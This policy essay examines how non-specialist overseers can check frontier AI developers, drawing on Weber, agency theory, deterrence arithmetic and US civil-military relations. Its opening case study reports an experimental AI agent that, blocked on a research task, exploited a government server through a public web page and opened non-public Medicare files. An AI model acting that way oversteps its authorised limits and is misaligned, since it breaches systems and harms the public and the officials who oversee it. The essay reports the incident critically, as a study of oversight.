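# Regulator expertise and credible civilian oversight of frontier AI developers

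## How people who are not specialists oversee people who are

Governments oversee many organisations whose staff know far more about the work than any official does. Armed forces, aircraft makers and banks are long-standing examples. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a recent one. An overseer is any person or body whose job is to check such an organisation on the public's behalf, with or without legal powers, such as a minister, a parliamentary committee, a regulator or a testing institute. Civilian control means that elected officials and their appointees, who do not belong to the organisation, hold final authority over it. Oversight and civilian control are both made harder by information asymmetry, the gap between what the organisation knows about its work and what the overseer knows.

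### The Medicare portal

In June of that year OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, was testing an experimental model as an agent, meaning software that takes a series of steps on its own towards a goal. Its task, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), was to find out how much government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. After having trouble getting the figures, the agent found a way on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) to make a government server carry out instructions sent through a public web page, with no account or password. It opened non-public files on the server, which belonged to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for aggregate figures from the national health insurance system.

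OpenAI's staff did not at first know about the Medicare breach. They had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. They had begun the review after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a US technology firm. On 10 September, about four weeks after the breach was recorded, OpenAI's security team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

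Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Four days later, OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had gone where they were not authorised to go and that it should have handled its response better. On 6 October, a parliamentary committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon apologised. He also agreed that without the company's email the breach "might not have been discovered" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. About the public inbox, he said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and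 had looked for technical people to tell (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

The overseers started with what OpenAI chose to report, and for much of the episode they had nothing else to go on. OpenAI had said that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its own models search some 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents. Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Members could ask how the companies had searched, but they had no records of their own to search.

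OpenAI's account also changed. The company wrote in its email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. By late September, A News' summary of the company's fuller statement included credentials among the things the model had accessed. Services Australia could check this itself because the server was its own and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, helped with the forensic work. But the government had to take OpenAI's word for what had happened inside the company's training runs.

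Services Australia's staff confirmed the hole within a few days of reading the email, so ignorance of AI does not fully explain what happened. They had no reason to look for it for twelve weeks, and then the email that gave them one sat unread in an inbox. The specialists were also unaware of the problem for the first eight of those weeks. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time and had just reported another intrusion, in New South Wales, within 48 hours.

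### The dilettante and the official

The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Economy and Society* (1922) that a political master facing a trained official is like a dilettante facing an expert. He thought it made little difference whether the master was a monarch, a president or a parliament. He added that officials tend to widen this gap in knowledge by keeping what they know secret.

Weber's remedy for officials' advantage in knowledge gets less attention than his account of the problem, but it is more useful. In *Parliament and Government in a Reconstructed Germany* (1918), he distinguished technical knowledge, which officials gain through training, from service knowledge, which consists of the facts of particular cases, kept in files that only insiders can see. He wanted members of parliament to have a right of inquiry, with power to inspect records and cross-examine experts under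 oath, so that they could get these facts without relying on officials' goodwill. He did not propose that they train as engineers or tax lawyers.

By that standard, the Sydney committee had about half of what it needed. It could question a senior witness in public, but it had no independent access to the company's files. The officials Weber described at least worked for the state, which paid them and could dismiss them, whereas OpenAI's staff work for a private company in another country.

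Overseers can lack information about a system even when they have the expertise to judge it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, discusses COMPAS, a statistical tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its predictions are barely better than those of untrained volunteers. Its method is a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if the owner disclosed the method, so a court order would solve most of the problem. Frontier models are harder to assess, and Rost argues that as systems advance, their overseers may become unable to judge even what they are shown. In the Medicare case, though, overseers mostly lacked information rather than expertise. A plain account of what had happened, sent to the right people in August, would have been enough for them to act on.

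### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists treat the same situation as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who usually knows more about it. An agent in this sense is a person or an organisation, here OpenAI, not software. Kenneth Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1985) distinguishes two kinds of information that the principal may lack.

Hidden information is something the agent knows and the principal does not. From 12 August to 10 September, OpenAI knew that its model had entered a government server, and nobody in the Australian government did. Hidden information also includes how capable an unreleased model is and how often its safeguards fail. Hidden action is conduct the principal cannot observe, such as how much care the agent takes. Before June, no Australian official could see how well OpenAI had isolated its training runs from the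 internet, or whether anybody was monitoring them.

Hidden information and hidden action need different remedies. An overseer can address hidden information by demanding disclosure or testing the model. These measures do little about hidden action, such as carelessness, because a company can report every incident promptly and still keep having them. To address hidden action, the overseer has to inspect the work while it is going on or set penalties heavy enough that the company takes care without being watched.

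The model fits governments and AI companies only loosely, because Australia had delegated nothing to OpenAI. Peter Feaver's theory of civilian control uses the same model, which fits more closely there because a state does delegate its defence to its army. Within government, voters delegate to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to agencies, and information can be delayed at any step. For example, the information in OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, a delay that involved no AI company.

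### How much an overseer has to know

Weber distinguishes only the dilettante from the expert, but most working overseers are somewhere in between. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists of science at Cardiff University, described this middle ground in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) and *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the skill needed to do the work oneself, such as a baker's ability to turn out a good loaf every morning. Interactional expertise is enough command of a field to question its practitioners and judge their answers, without being able to do the work. A football journalist with thirty years' experience may never have played professionally and could not do so now, but she can still tell when a manager's explanation of a defeat is nonsense, and the manager knows that she can.

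Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves but had never done their work. In a test he reported in 2006, he and a physicist from the field answered the same technical questions, and nine other specialists tried to tell which was which. Seven could not decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The test was small and covered only talk, but talk is most of what an overseer does with specialists, whether asking questions, listening, or noticing when an answer does not make sense.

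Collins and Evans hold that interactional expertise comes from long conversation with practitioners. Someone who has only read a field's papers has what they call primary source knowledge, and may badly misjudge which papers the field takes seriously. An official who has studied every safety document a developer publishes still has only this kind of knowledge. To gain interactional expertise, she has to spend time with people who build frontier models, and most of them work for the companies she oversees.

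### Capture, and what makes oversight credible

The need for expertise creates a risk of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve or defer to those it oversees. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes three routes to it. Materialist capture works through money and jobs, such as campaign donations or the prospect of a job in the industry. Cultural capture is slower, and happens as officials come to see people in the industry as part of their own group, or as their superiors in status, and grow loyal to them. Information capture occurs when a company floods the regulator with material, or passes on only a selection, and the regulator has no other source to check it against. Von Knebel also draws on Carpenter and Moss (2013) to distinguish weak capture, in which regulation does less good than it could, from strong capture,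 in which the public would be better off without the regulation.

Information capture is the most likely of these kinds of capture in AI because it requires neither bribery nor bad faith. After the breach, OpenAI offered the affected agencies technical support and announced an Australian task force with independent experts to recommend how developers and governments should work together. These offers are useful, but if the agencies had nobody else to ask, the offers would also let OpenAI shape what its overseers know. There is no sign that they softened the government's stance. Six weeks later, it announced a new regulator with power to impose penalties.

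Oversight is credible when it can find serious problems and act on them, and when the organisations being overseen expect it to do both. Rost uses a related test from the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, who held that accountability needs information about an organisation's conduct, a competent body to which the organisation must justify itself, and judgment, meaning consequences for poor performance. In October 2026 Australia had information, though it came late and from the company, and a body that demanded justification, but it had no consequences to impose. Bovens's test leaves out expectation. Much of oversight's effect depends on what companies expect, because a company decides what to report before any official knows there is something to ask about.

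### When concealment pays

A piece of arithmetic makes the role of expectation plain. It follows the reasoning of Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which a would-be offender weighs the gain against the expected penalty. Suppose a company has found a problem and can either report it or hide it. Hiding it brings a gain *g*. The overseer detects the problem with probability *d*, acts on what it has detected with probability *a*, and then imposes a penalty *F*. Concealment does not pay when

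*d* × *a* × *F* > *g*.

Let *g* be 100 and *F* be 1,000, in any unit of money. These numbers, like the probabilities that follow, are illustrative.

An overseer with strong powers and little skill might detect 5% of hidden problems (*d* = 0.05) and act on 90% of those (*a* = 0.9). The expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 45, and the company does better to conceal. A skilled overseer with weak powers, or one whose political superiors will not back it, might detect 40% and act on 10%. The expected penalty is then 40, a slightly weaker deterrent. If the overseer has both skill and the will to act (*d* = 0.4, *a* = 0.9), the expected penalty is 360, and the company does better to report.

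Because the terms multiply, a value near zero in any one of them makes the product small even when the others are high. A legislature can try to compensate with larger fines, but *F* would have to exceed 2,200 in the low-skill case and 2,500 in the low-will case to make concealment unprofitable. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh, commenting on the Australian plans, thought it almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough and wanted the people in charge of them to be criminally liable.

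Deterrence depends on what the company believes *d* and *a* to be. If the company thinks a capable overseer is incompetent, the overseer will not deter it until it has caught someone breaking the rules.

The Medicare case fits the formula badly. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notifying the government was at their own discretion. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was not clear that the breach had broken any Australian law. With *F* near zero, the formula predicts that OpenAI would keep quiet, but it still wrote, though late and to the wrong address. The formula treats a company as a single calculating decision-maker and leaves out reputation, the chance that an employee talks, the value of good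 long-term relations with a government, and conscience.

It also assumes that the company already knows about the problem, which is probably the most serious omission. OpenAI learned of the breach only because it went looking. If penalties fall hardest on companies that know, they give companies a reason to stop looking, and a bigger *F* strengthens that reason. Australia's reviewers seem to have recognized this. According to Bot Mutiny, they recommended exploring protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses.

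The rest of the Australian response can be read as an attempt to address each term. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) opened its review on 24 September, and PM&C's *Terms of Reference* include the question of whether existing offences and penalties are enough to deter. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and promised a regulator that would evaluate models independently, which bears on *d*, and enforce significant penalties, which bears on *F*. He spoke of mandatory incident reporting, but Bot Mutiny quotes wording under which the government need only "consider" it. Legislation is due in 2027, though no statute can settle in advance whether the regulator will be willing to act.

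### False alarms

Skill also matters in a way that the formula includes only implicitly, in *a*. If an overseer raises the alarm too often, nobody will act on it.

As an illustration, suppose 5 of 100 model releases are unsafe. An unskilled overseer catches 3 of the unsafe releases and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones, while a skilled overseer catches 4 and wrongly flags 5%.

| | Unskilled overseer | Skilled overseer |
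|---|---|---|
| Unsafe releases caught, of 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe releases wrongly flagged, of 95 | 28.5 | 4.75 |
| Total warnings | 31.5 | 8.75 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 9.5% | 45.7% |

The skilled overseer catches only one more unsafe release in a hundred than the unskilled one. The larger difference is in false alarms. Nearly half of the skilled overseer's warnings are correct, compared with about one in ten of the unskilled overseer's. Because unsafe releases are rare, even a moderate error rate on the many safe ones can produce more false alarms than true ones.

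A minister who halts a release at every warning from the unskilled overseer will stop 28 or 29 safe products in order to stop 3 unsafe ones, and the companies will be able to show her this. After a year or two she discounts the warnings. If we assume, crudely, that she comes to act on warnings about as often as they have proved right, a company that knowingly releases an unsafe model faces an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.095 × 1,000, or about 57, under the unskilled overseer and 0.8 × 0.457 × 1,000, or about 366, under the skilled one. With a gain of 100 from the release, the company takes the risk under the unskilled overseer but not under the skilled one. Most of the difference in penalty arises because the minister believes the skilled overseer more often.

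A careful minister would weigh the harm of a needless halt against the harm that a justified one prevents, rather than discount the overseer's warnings mechanically. On these numbers, she should heed even the unskilled overseer if an unsafe release would do more than 9.5 times the damage of a needless halt; for the skilled overseer, the ratio is about 1.2. If the danger is that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, a few weeks' delay does little harm by comparison. So a poor overseer can still be worth having where the stakes are very high. It is less clear that it would survive, because every false alarm immediately hurts companies with good lawyers, while the disasters it prevents never happen and so earn it no support.

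Something similar may have happened on a small scale at Services Australia. Anyone could send security tips to its address, so it presumably received many worthless ones, and staff checked it once a day. OpenAI's message was urgent and mostly accurate, but it waited with the rest.

The real values of *d* and *a* cannot be calculated and have to come from institutions that have tried this kind of oversight: armed forces and their civilian masters, reviewers of nuclear war plans, aircraft certifiers, bank examiners and, more recently, the bodies that governments and companies have set up for AI. Can non-specialists oversee specialists, and if so, do they do it by learning the work or by controlling something else, such as budgets, appointments and access to files? Do specialists heed an overseer only if they respect its expertise, or is legal authority enough? Where technical depth is needed,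 how does a public body acquire it? Von Knebel reviews the usual means, including secondments (temporary loans of staff between industry and government), advisory panels and joint research, and warns that borrowed expertise may make an agency more dependent on industry if the agency retains none of it.

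## The US military: civilian authority without equal expertise

Writers on political control of expert organisations often start with armed forces, because the gap in expertise is wide and the legal authority is clear. A US president needs no military experience to command the armed forces, and Congress declares war, funds the forces and makes the rules that govern them. Officers spend decades learning the work, and they hold the weapons. Bland (1999), in *Managing the ‘Expert Problem’ in Civil-Military Relations*, follows the political scientist Samuel Huntington in seeing the relationship between military experts and civilian ministers as the modern problem of civil-military relations. Bland adds that officers' advantage comes from their job as well as their knowledge, because governments charge them with carrying out policy, which also involves interpreting it.

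US law requires the secretary of defense to come from civilian life and limits how recently the secretary may have served as a military officer. When Donald Trump chose James Mattis, a retired Marine general, the law barred senior officers until they had been retired for seven years, and no president had asked Congress for an exception in about 65 years, as Friend explains in *Mightier Than the Sword*. Congress has since lengthened the wait to ten years for generals and admirals. Legislators evidently thought that the secretary's distance from the officer corps mattered more than up-to-date knowledge of it. But the Defense Department and the military services also employ about 680,000 civilians, some of whom have spent their careers checking officers' budgets and plans.

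### Huntington's division of labour

Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) gives the most influential account of how civilians can control a military that has more expertise than they do. It describes two kinds of control. In subjective control, a civilian group such as a party or a social class keeps officers loyal by making them share its outlook. In objective control, civilians leave officers a sphere of their own, and officers stay out of politics in return. The key to objective control is "the recognition of autonomous military professionalism" (quoted in Classics of Strategy, *The Soldier and the State*). Huntington expected a professional officer corps to serve any civilian group that held legitimate authority.

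In Huntington's theory, a civilian who knows nothing about war may overrule any officer on whether to fight, against whom and for what purpose. The civilian also has the authority to interfere in how officers fight, but should not use it, because interference produces bad orders and weakens the professionalism that keeps officers obedient. Civilians therefore need to learn very little about war, which may help explain why generations of officers have liked the theory.

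Political ends and military means are hard to separate. In 1991, after US-led forces had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, General Norman Schwarzkopf drafted the ceasefire terms, and Washington approved them with one word changed. The National Interest's *Fighting Men*, a review of Eliot Cohen's work, recounts that Schwarzkopf also let Saddam Hussein keep flying helicopters, which Hussein promptly used to massacre his domestic opponents and stay in power. Civilians who leave military details to experts still need to know enough about those details to recognise the few that are political.

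The sociologist Morris Janowitz argued in *The Professional Soldier* (1960) that military decisions are inherently political and that civilians and officers should make them together. Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) goes further and links Huntington's influence on officers to the US military's failures in long counterinsurgency campaigns. This link is hard to establish because there were many other reasons for those failures.

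The historical record is a bigger problem for Huntington. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Peter Feaver's work shows that civilians regularly intruded into military matters during the Cold War, and that the officer corps became more civilian and more political. By Huntington's reasoning, this should have weakened both civilian control and military effectiveness, but officers kept obeying civilians and the United States won the Cold War.

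### Cohen's unequal dialogue

Cohen, who had studied under Huntington at Harvard, called the idea of leaving soldiers a free hand the "normal theory" and attacked it in *Supreme Command* (2002). He examined how Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion repeatedly broke with it as wartime leaders. Each held what Cohen called an unequal dialogue with his commanders, in which both sides spoke bluntly and often, and nobody doubted that the civilian would decide. The leader made commanders explain and justify their plans, kept asking when the answers were poor, and sometimes overruled them. In March 1865 Lincoln forbade General Ulysses Grant to discuss any political question with the Confederate commander, Robert E. Lee. *The National Interest* contrasts that order with the freedom Washington gave Schwarzkopf.

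Cohen lets civilians overrule officers on anything, including tactics, but the four leaders he profiles in *Supreme Command* studied war as if it were their own profession, according to the book's publisher. Ben-Gurion, for example, spent weeks in 1947 interviewing the commanders of the Haganah, the Jewish underground army, about its weapons, training and organisation. He was acquiring what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. Unlike an outside student of the subject, he also had the power to make the commanders talk to him.

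A civilian can also learn from disagreements among the experts. In a PBS interview about *Supreme Command*, Cohen said that officers often disagree and that civilians then have to arbitrate. A president who cannot tell whether an Army plan is sound can ask the Air Force to critique it.

The book's weakness is that Cohen chose four leaders who probed and won, so his cases cannot show how often probing fails. Reason's *Command Performances* asks whether an uninspired leader's prying might bring disaster, and FindLaw's *Supreme Command* asks whether lesser statesmen could imitate these four. Cohen does discuss Vietnam, where he blames civilians for giving the armed forces too little direction, not for restricting them. But if a critic can blame every failure on too little probing or the wrong kind, the theory becomes hard to refute.

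The 2003 invasion of Iraq is an awkward case for Cohen. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, questioned his commanders hard and pressed for a smaller force than many of them wanted. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that occupying the country could take several hundred thousand soldiers, and Rumsfeld's deputy publicly dismissed the estimate. The invading force won quickly but was then too small to keep order. President George W. Bush had read Cohen's book on holiday the previous summer, though nobody has shown that it affected his decisions. Rumsfeld certainly questioned his commanders, but it is less clear that he listened to their answers, which a dialogue also requires.

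### Feaver's armed servants

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, treats civilians as the principal and officers as their agent. He argues that whether officers obey depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. Officers are "working" when they do what civilians want in the way civilians want it, and "shirking" when they follow their own preferences instead. An officer can shirk without being lazy, for example by leaking a plan to the press, inflating an estimate of the troops a mission would need, or carrying out an order slowly.

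The officer's choice follows something close to the deterrence condition in the previous section, except that the gain from shirking depends on how far the officer's preferences differ from the civilians'. Civilians decide how closely to watch. They can rely on the press and rival services to raise the alarm, or they can pay for audits, inspections and detailed reporting. The second approach takes more time and money, so sensible civilians use it selectively.

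Feaver used the model to explain the quarrels of the 1990s. Officers resisted President Bill Clinton more openly than they had resisted his predecessors, partly because they did not expect him to punish them. Clinton had avoided the Vietnam draft, and he faced a very popular chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Colin Powell. In this account, Clinton's poor standing weakened his control by making it politically risky to punish officers. *Agency Theory*, a review of Feaver's work, describes a rival explanation from Michael Desch, who argues that civilian control is weakest when the outside threat is lowest. That also fits the 1990s, so the decade alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

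Feaver's account covers how officers should behave as well as how they do. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes his view that less expert civilians are "still rightfully in charge". Elsewhere he says that civilians have a right to be wrong. They may overrule officers on any lawful matter, however little they know about it, because voters can remove them but not generals. Officers may argue against a decision, but the Modern War Institute's *A Deferential, Partisan Public and the Future of Democratic Civil-Military Relations* interprets the principle to mean that they should do so in private.

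The argument for civilians' right to be wrong is that an officer can estimate what a withdrawal will do to the army's position but has no special knowledge of how much danger the public should accept in exchange for something else it wants. A commentary from Tufts University defends the right of elected officials to gamble with the nation's security. In late 2006 Bush decided to send more troops to Iraq although many senior commanders opposed it. Feaver, who worked on the White House's National Security Council staff at the time, later analysed the decision as a dispute between a school that sees civilian mismanagement as the main danger in war and one that sees the main danger as a lack of authoritative, well-informed civilian guidance. Violence in Iraq fell after the troops arrived, for reasons that historians still debate. Bush had the same right to decide on the invasion in 2003, and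 the results were much worse, so the principle settles who decides without improving the decision.

As a description of officers' behaviour, the model leaves out conviction and makes punishment look easier than it is. *Principled Agents* (2017), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, adds the culture of each armed service to the calculation, since officers who have absorbed a norm of obedience may follow orders even when nobody is checking. For *Bargaining with the Military* (2023), Payne interviewed dozens of former officials and top commanders about the Iraq war and found that presidents bargained with generals who were in theory their subordinates.

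Better monitoring does not necessarily end the bargaining. Coletta and Feaver (2006) argue in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* that officers who see new surveillance technology taking away their autonomy will bargain harder over the resources a president commits to a crisis. Overseers who gain better monitoring may therefore meet resistance on other issues.

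### What officers and the public accept

In 1998 and 1999 the Triangle Institute for Security Studies surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 1,000 US adults and a non-representative sample of 2,901 military officers. It asked whether civilian officials "rather than high ranking military officers" should have the last word on using force. Although they were the specialists, the officers accepted civilian authority more readily than the public did. Only 7.9% of them preferred to give officers the final say, compared with 44.4% of the public. Officers may have known which answer their training required, but the gap is very large.

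About 12% of the officers thought service members should be free to criticise senior civilians in public, but 68% thought it proper for the military to campaign publicly for military policies it favoured.

In *No Right to Be Wrong*, Krebs, Ralston and Rapport asked 1,921 US adults more directly about deference in June 2019. Just over half said the president should reject a proposed mission if senior officers object, "even if the president thinks the mission worthwhile", rather than only if the president agrees with them. When officers approved of a mission that the president thought not worthwhile, nearly 40% wanted him to go ahead anyway. Just over 45% wanted him to follow officers against his own judgment on how to use forces on the battlefield. Huntington's division of labour suggests that people would defer far more on battlefield methods than on whether to fight, but respondents hardly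 distinguished between the two.

As a baseline, the survey included the same questions about the president's civilian advisers. The table shows the percentage of each group who wanted the president to follow the advice against his own judgment.

| Advice to the president | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian advisers object to a mission | 25.5% | 49.1% | 34.1% |
| Senior officers object to a mission | 39.4% | 58.6% | 51.1% |
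| Civilian advisers approve a mission | 23.0% | 38.1% | 27.1% |
| Senior officers approve a mission | 30.6% | 48.6% | 36.7% |

Respondents deferred to officers more than to civilian advisers, by 8 to 17 percentage points depending on the question and the group. Much of the deference to officers is evidently deference to advisers of any kind. When several influences were considered together, respondents' deference to civilian experts was by far the strongest predictor of their deference to officers.

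Views also differed by party, and people seem to want experts to restrain a president mainly when they dislike him. In a 2013 survey by Kori Schake and James Mattis, when Barack Obama was president, 34% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats said that a wartime president should basically follow the generals' advice. By 2019, with Trump in office, 11% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats said so.

That explanation led Krebs and his colleagues to predict that the parties would switch sides again under Joe Biden. *More Deferential but Also More Political* (Krebs and Ralston, 2021) repeated some of the Triangle questions with 913 respondents in June 2021 and reported that the prediction had been wrong. Republicans had not come to welcome generals as a check on a Democratic president. Their support for public advocacy by the military had fallen from nearly 90% in the late 1990s to 69%, which Krebs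 and Ralston attributed to Republican politicians' attacks on senior officers. The share of all respondents who wanted civilians to have the final say had dropped from 53% to 43%. The 2021 respondents came from an online panel, so differences in how the surveys recruited people may account for part of the fall.

### Obedience and esteem

These surveys bear on whether an overseer's authority depends on respect, but they measure two separate things, obedience to orders and esteem for a person's ability or character. In the 2019 survey, 84% of respondents trusted military officers at least a little. Of those, 47% said their main reason was that officers put the country first, and only 26% said it was that officers were good at their work. Among respondents who trusted officers a lot, 48% wanted the president to give way to a military objection, compared with 60% of those who distrusted them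 a lot. Party loyalty probably explains this odd result, but it still shows that people can esteem experts without wanting to be ruled by them.

What specialists think of the civilians above them matters more to an overseer. *Twice the Citizen* draws on the Triangle survey of officers, a 2014 survey of 275 veterans and a 2020 survey of 770 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In all three, respondents who thought military culture superior to civilian culture were more likely to favour actions that undermine civilian control. The paper's explanation is that people who look down on civilian society come to see its leaders as illegitimate. The surveys measured attitudes rather than conduct, and the contempt they measured was for civilians' way of life, so they do not show that officers disobey civilians for knowing too little about war.

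In an experiment by Tyler Jost and Joshua Kertzer that varied the backgrounds of policy advisers, Americans were more willing to endorse recommendations from advisers with military experience, even on matters well beyond the use of force. The respondents were members of the public, so the result suggests that voters are more receptive to civilians who have military experience. It remains unclear whether officers also obey such civilians more willingly.

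Under US military law, an officer commits one offence by disobeying a lawful order and a separate one by using contemptuous words against the president. In 2010 Obama dismissed General Stanley McChrystal, his commander in Afghanistan, after *Rolling Stone* quoted him and his staff making scornful remarks about civilian officials. McChrystal had not refused an order. In 2021 Biden overruled senior commanders who opposed leaving Afghanistan, and they carried out the withdrawal.

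So civilians can get direct orders obeyed without being admired for their military knowledge. That admiration probably matters more for what nobody can order, such as a frank warning or an option the civilian did not think to request. An officer who thinks a minister cannot follow a full explanation has little reason to give one. Fear may also make officers less forthcoming. *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (Brooks 2025) reports that in his second term Trump removed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and many other senior officers, choosing replacements he considered more loyal. Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor who has worked at the Defense Department, concludes that civilians are certainly in control. But officers who expect to be dismissed for displeasing the president have less reason to speak bluntly, and Cohen's dialogue depends on officers speaking bluntly.

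### Contractors and the price of control

The military's dealings with private companies are closer to the AI case than its chain of command is. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, study how the US government has tried to control the companies that develop autonomous weapons. They name two dangers, shirking, which they use in the narrower sense of poor effort, and slippage, which means developing or using a technology in ways the state does not want, including letting it reach a rival country.

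Johansen and Kruck argue that a state which relies on outsiders wants them to be both highly skilled and easy to control, but cannot maximize both. Skilled companies are hard to direct because they know things the state does not and have other customers. Tight control slows them down or wastes their independent judgment. Johansen and Kruck describe four ways of managing this trade-off, and expect the choice to depend on how fast technology is changing and how intense the rivalry between major powers is.

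| Mode of control | What the state does | When they expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its own capacities with those of companies | Both pressures moderate |
| Soft regulation | Encourages voluntary codes and enforces little | Rapid technological change dominates |
| Centralised capacity-building | Builds the expertise inside government | Geopolitical rivalry dominates |
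| Hard regulation | Sets binding rules, monitors companies and punishes violations | Both pressures strong |

According to their history, the United States has moved through all four arrangements over several decades, in the order shown. Each disappointed officials in some way, and they replaced it with another. The account fits this sequence well, but it covers only one country and one kind of weapon. Whether a period counts as one of "strong" or "moderate" change is also a matter of judgment, which leaves room to fit the theory to the outcome.

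Relying more on contractors' skill also does not always mean less control. Hard regulation still uses the companies' expertise but gives up some of it for more control. How much is lost presumably depends on who writes the rules. Officials who understand the work can tell which restrictions prevent harm and which only slow people down, so technical expertise inside government may make the trade-off less severe.

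### How far AI companies resemble an army

Several parts of the military case apply to AI. Officials who oversee AI companies can use Cohen's method of asking for explanations until the answers make sense. They can also use disagreements between developers, since one developer's engineers may be able to judge another's safety claims. Feaver's reasoning about monitoring applies to companies as well as officers.

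The comparison is weaker on the power to compel, because a government has less of it over an AI company than over its own military. The state appoints and pays officers, the Senate confirms senior promotions, and every officer swears an oath to the Constitution. A president can quickly remove a general from command. An AI company's staff answer to managers and owners, and an engineer who dislikes a government's demands can resign and join a competitor, perhaps in another country. A US general who refused to testify to Congress would be unlikely to keep his command, but when Sam Altman declined to appear before the Australian committee, its members had to question his deputy.

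Funding also gives the government less control over AI developers than over the military. Congress funds all of the armed forces. Private firms, Johansen and Kruck point out, innovate more in response to commercial opportunities than to geopolitical pressures. A government can attach conditions to its contracts, but a company with enough other customers can turn the contracts down.

A regulator also lacks the right to be wrong in Feaver's sense. An officer has to carry out a foolish order if it is lawful. A US company that receives a foolish order from a regulator can go to court, and judges can strike the order down as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency cannot give adequate reasons for it. Because a regulator has to defend its reasoning against the company's own experts, it needs more technical knowledge to enforce a decision than a defense secretary, who can rely more on authority.

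Brooks raises a more basic doubt about the comparison. She argues that scholars have concentrated on civilian control of the military because they assumed that only the military could coerce people on a large scale. She lists newer means of coercion, including cyberattacks, AI, disinformation, manipulation of financial markets and engineered biological weapons, and notes that private organisations and even individuals can now use some of them. An elected government could therefore have full control of its military and still not control the country's most important sources of coercive power.

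Brooks's examples from 2025 show the danger of copying military command too closely. In June, Trump sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles to support his immigration policy, and they obeyed. She notes that the legality of such deployments is hotly contested. Military obedience protects the public only to the extent that the civilians giving the orders are accountable. If a president could command AI developers as he commands the Marines, the specialists would obey, but he would also directly control one of the new means of coercion on Brooks's list.

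## Civilian reviews of the US nuclear war plan, 1960 to 1991

US presidents had full legal authority over the plan for nuclear war, but for most of the Cold War they did not know what it would do. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) set out which targets US bombers and missiles would strike, with which weapons and in what order. Three groups of civilians tried to find out how military officers had built the plan, though none of these civilians could have written it. A White House scientist's visit in 1960 changed almost nothing. Robert McNamara's Pentagon added options to the plan, but all of them were still large attacks. A team under Franklin Miller, a civil servant, helped remove more than a third of the targets.

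### The plan and its authors

By the late 1950s several US commands had nuclear weapons, and each planned its own attacks. In a September 1961 briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1961) cited an analysis showing that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, was due to strike only about half of the scheduled targets. The commands met to compare target lists but kept duplicating one another's work. In August 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower ordered a single plan. He assigned it to a new joint staff at SAC's headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, under SAC's commander, General Thomas Power.

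*The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents, shows that under the first plan, forces on high alert would have retaliated with 1,706 weapons against 725 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. If the United States had warning and struck first with all its forces, it would have used 3,240 weapons against 1,060 targets. The historian Fred Kaplan, who saw Navy files before the Navy closed them again, found an estimate that the full attack would kill 285 million people.

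Eisenhower knew more about war than any president since Ulysses Grant, yet he approved a plan he had not been able to examine. The alternative, letting the services keep planning separately, was plainly worse. His defense secretary, Thomas Gates, also thought that only SAC had the computers for the work. The Navy checked that claim two months after the decision and concluded that SAC used computers for less than 5% of the targeting.

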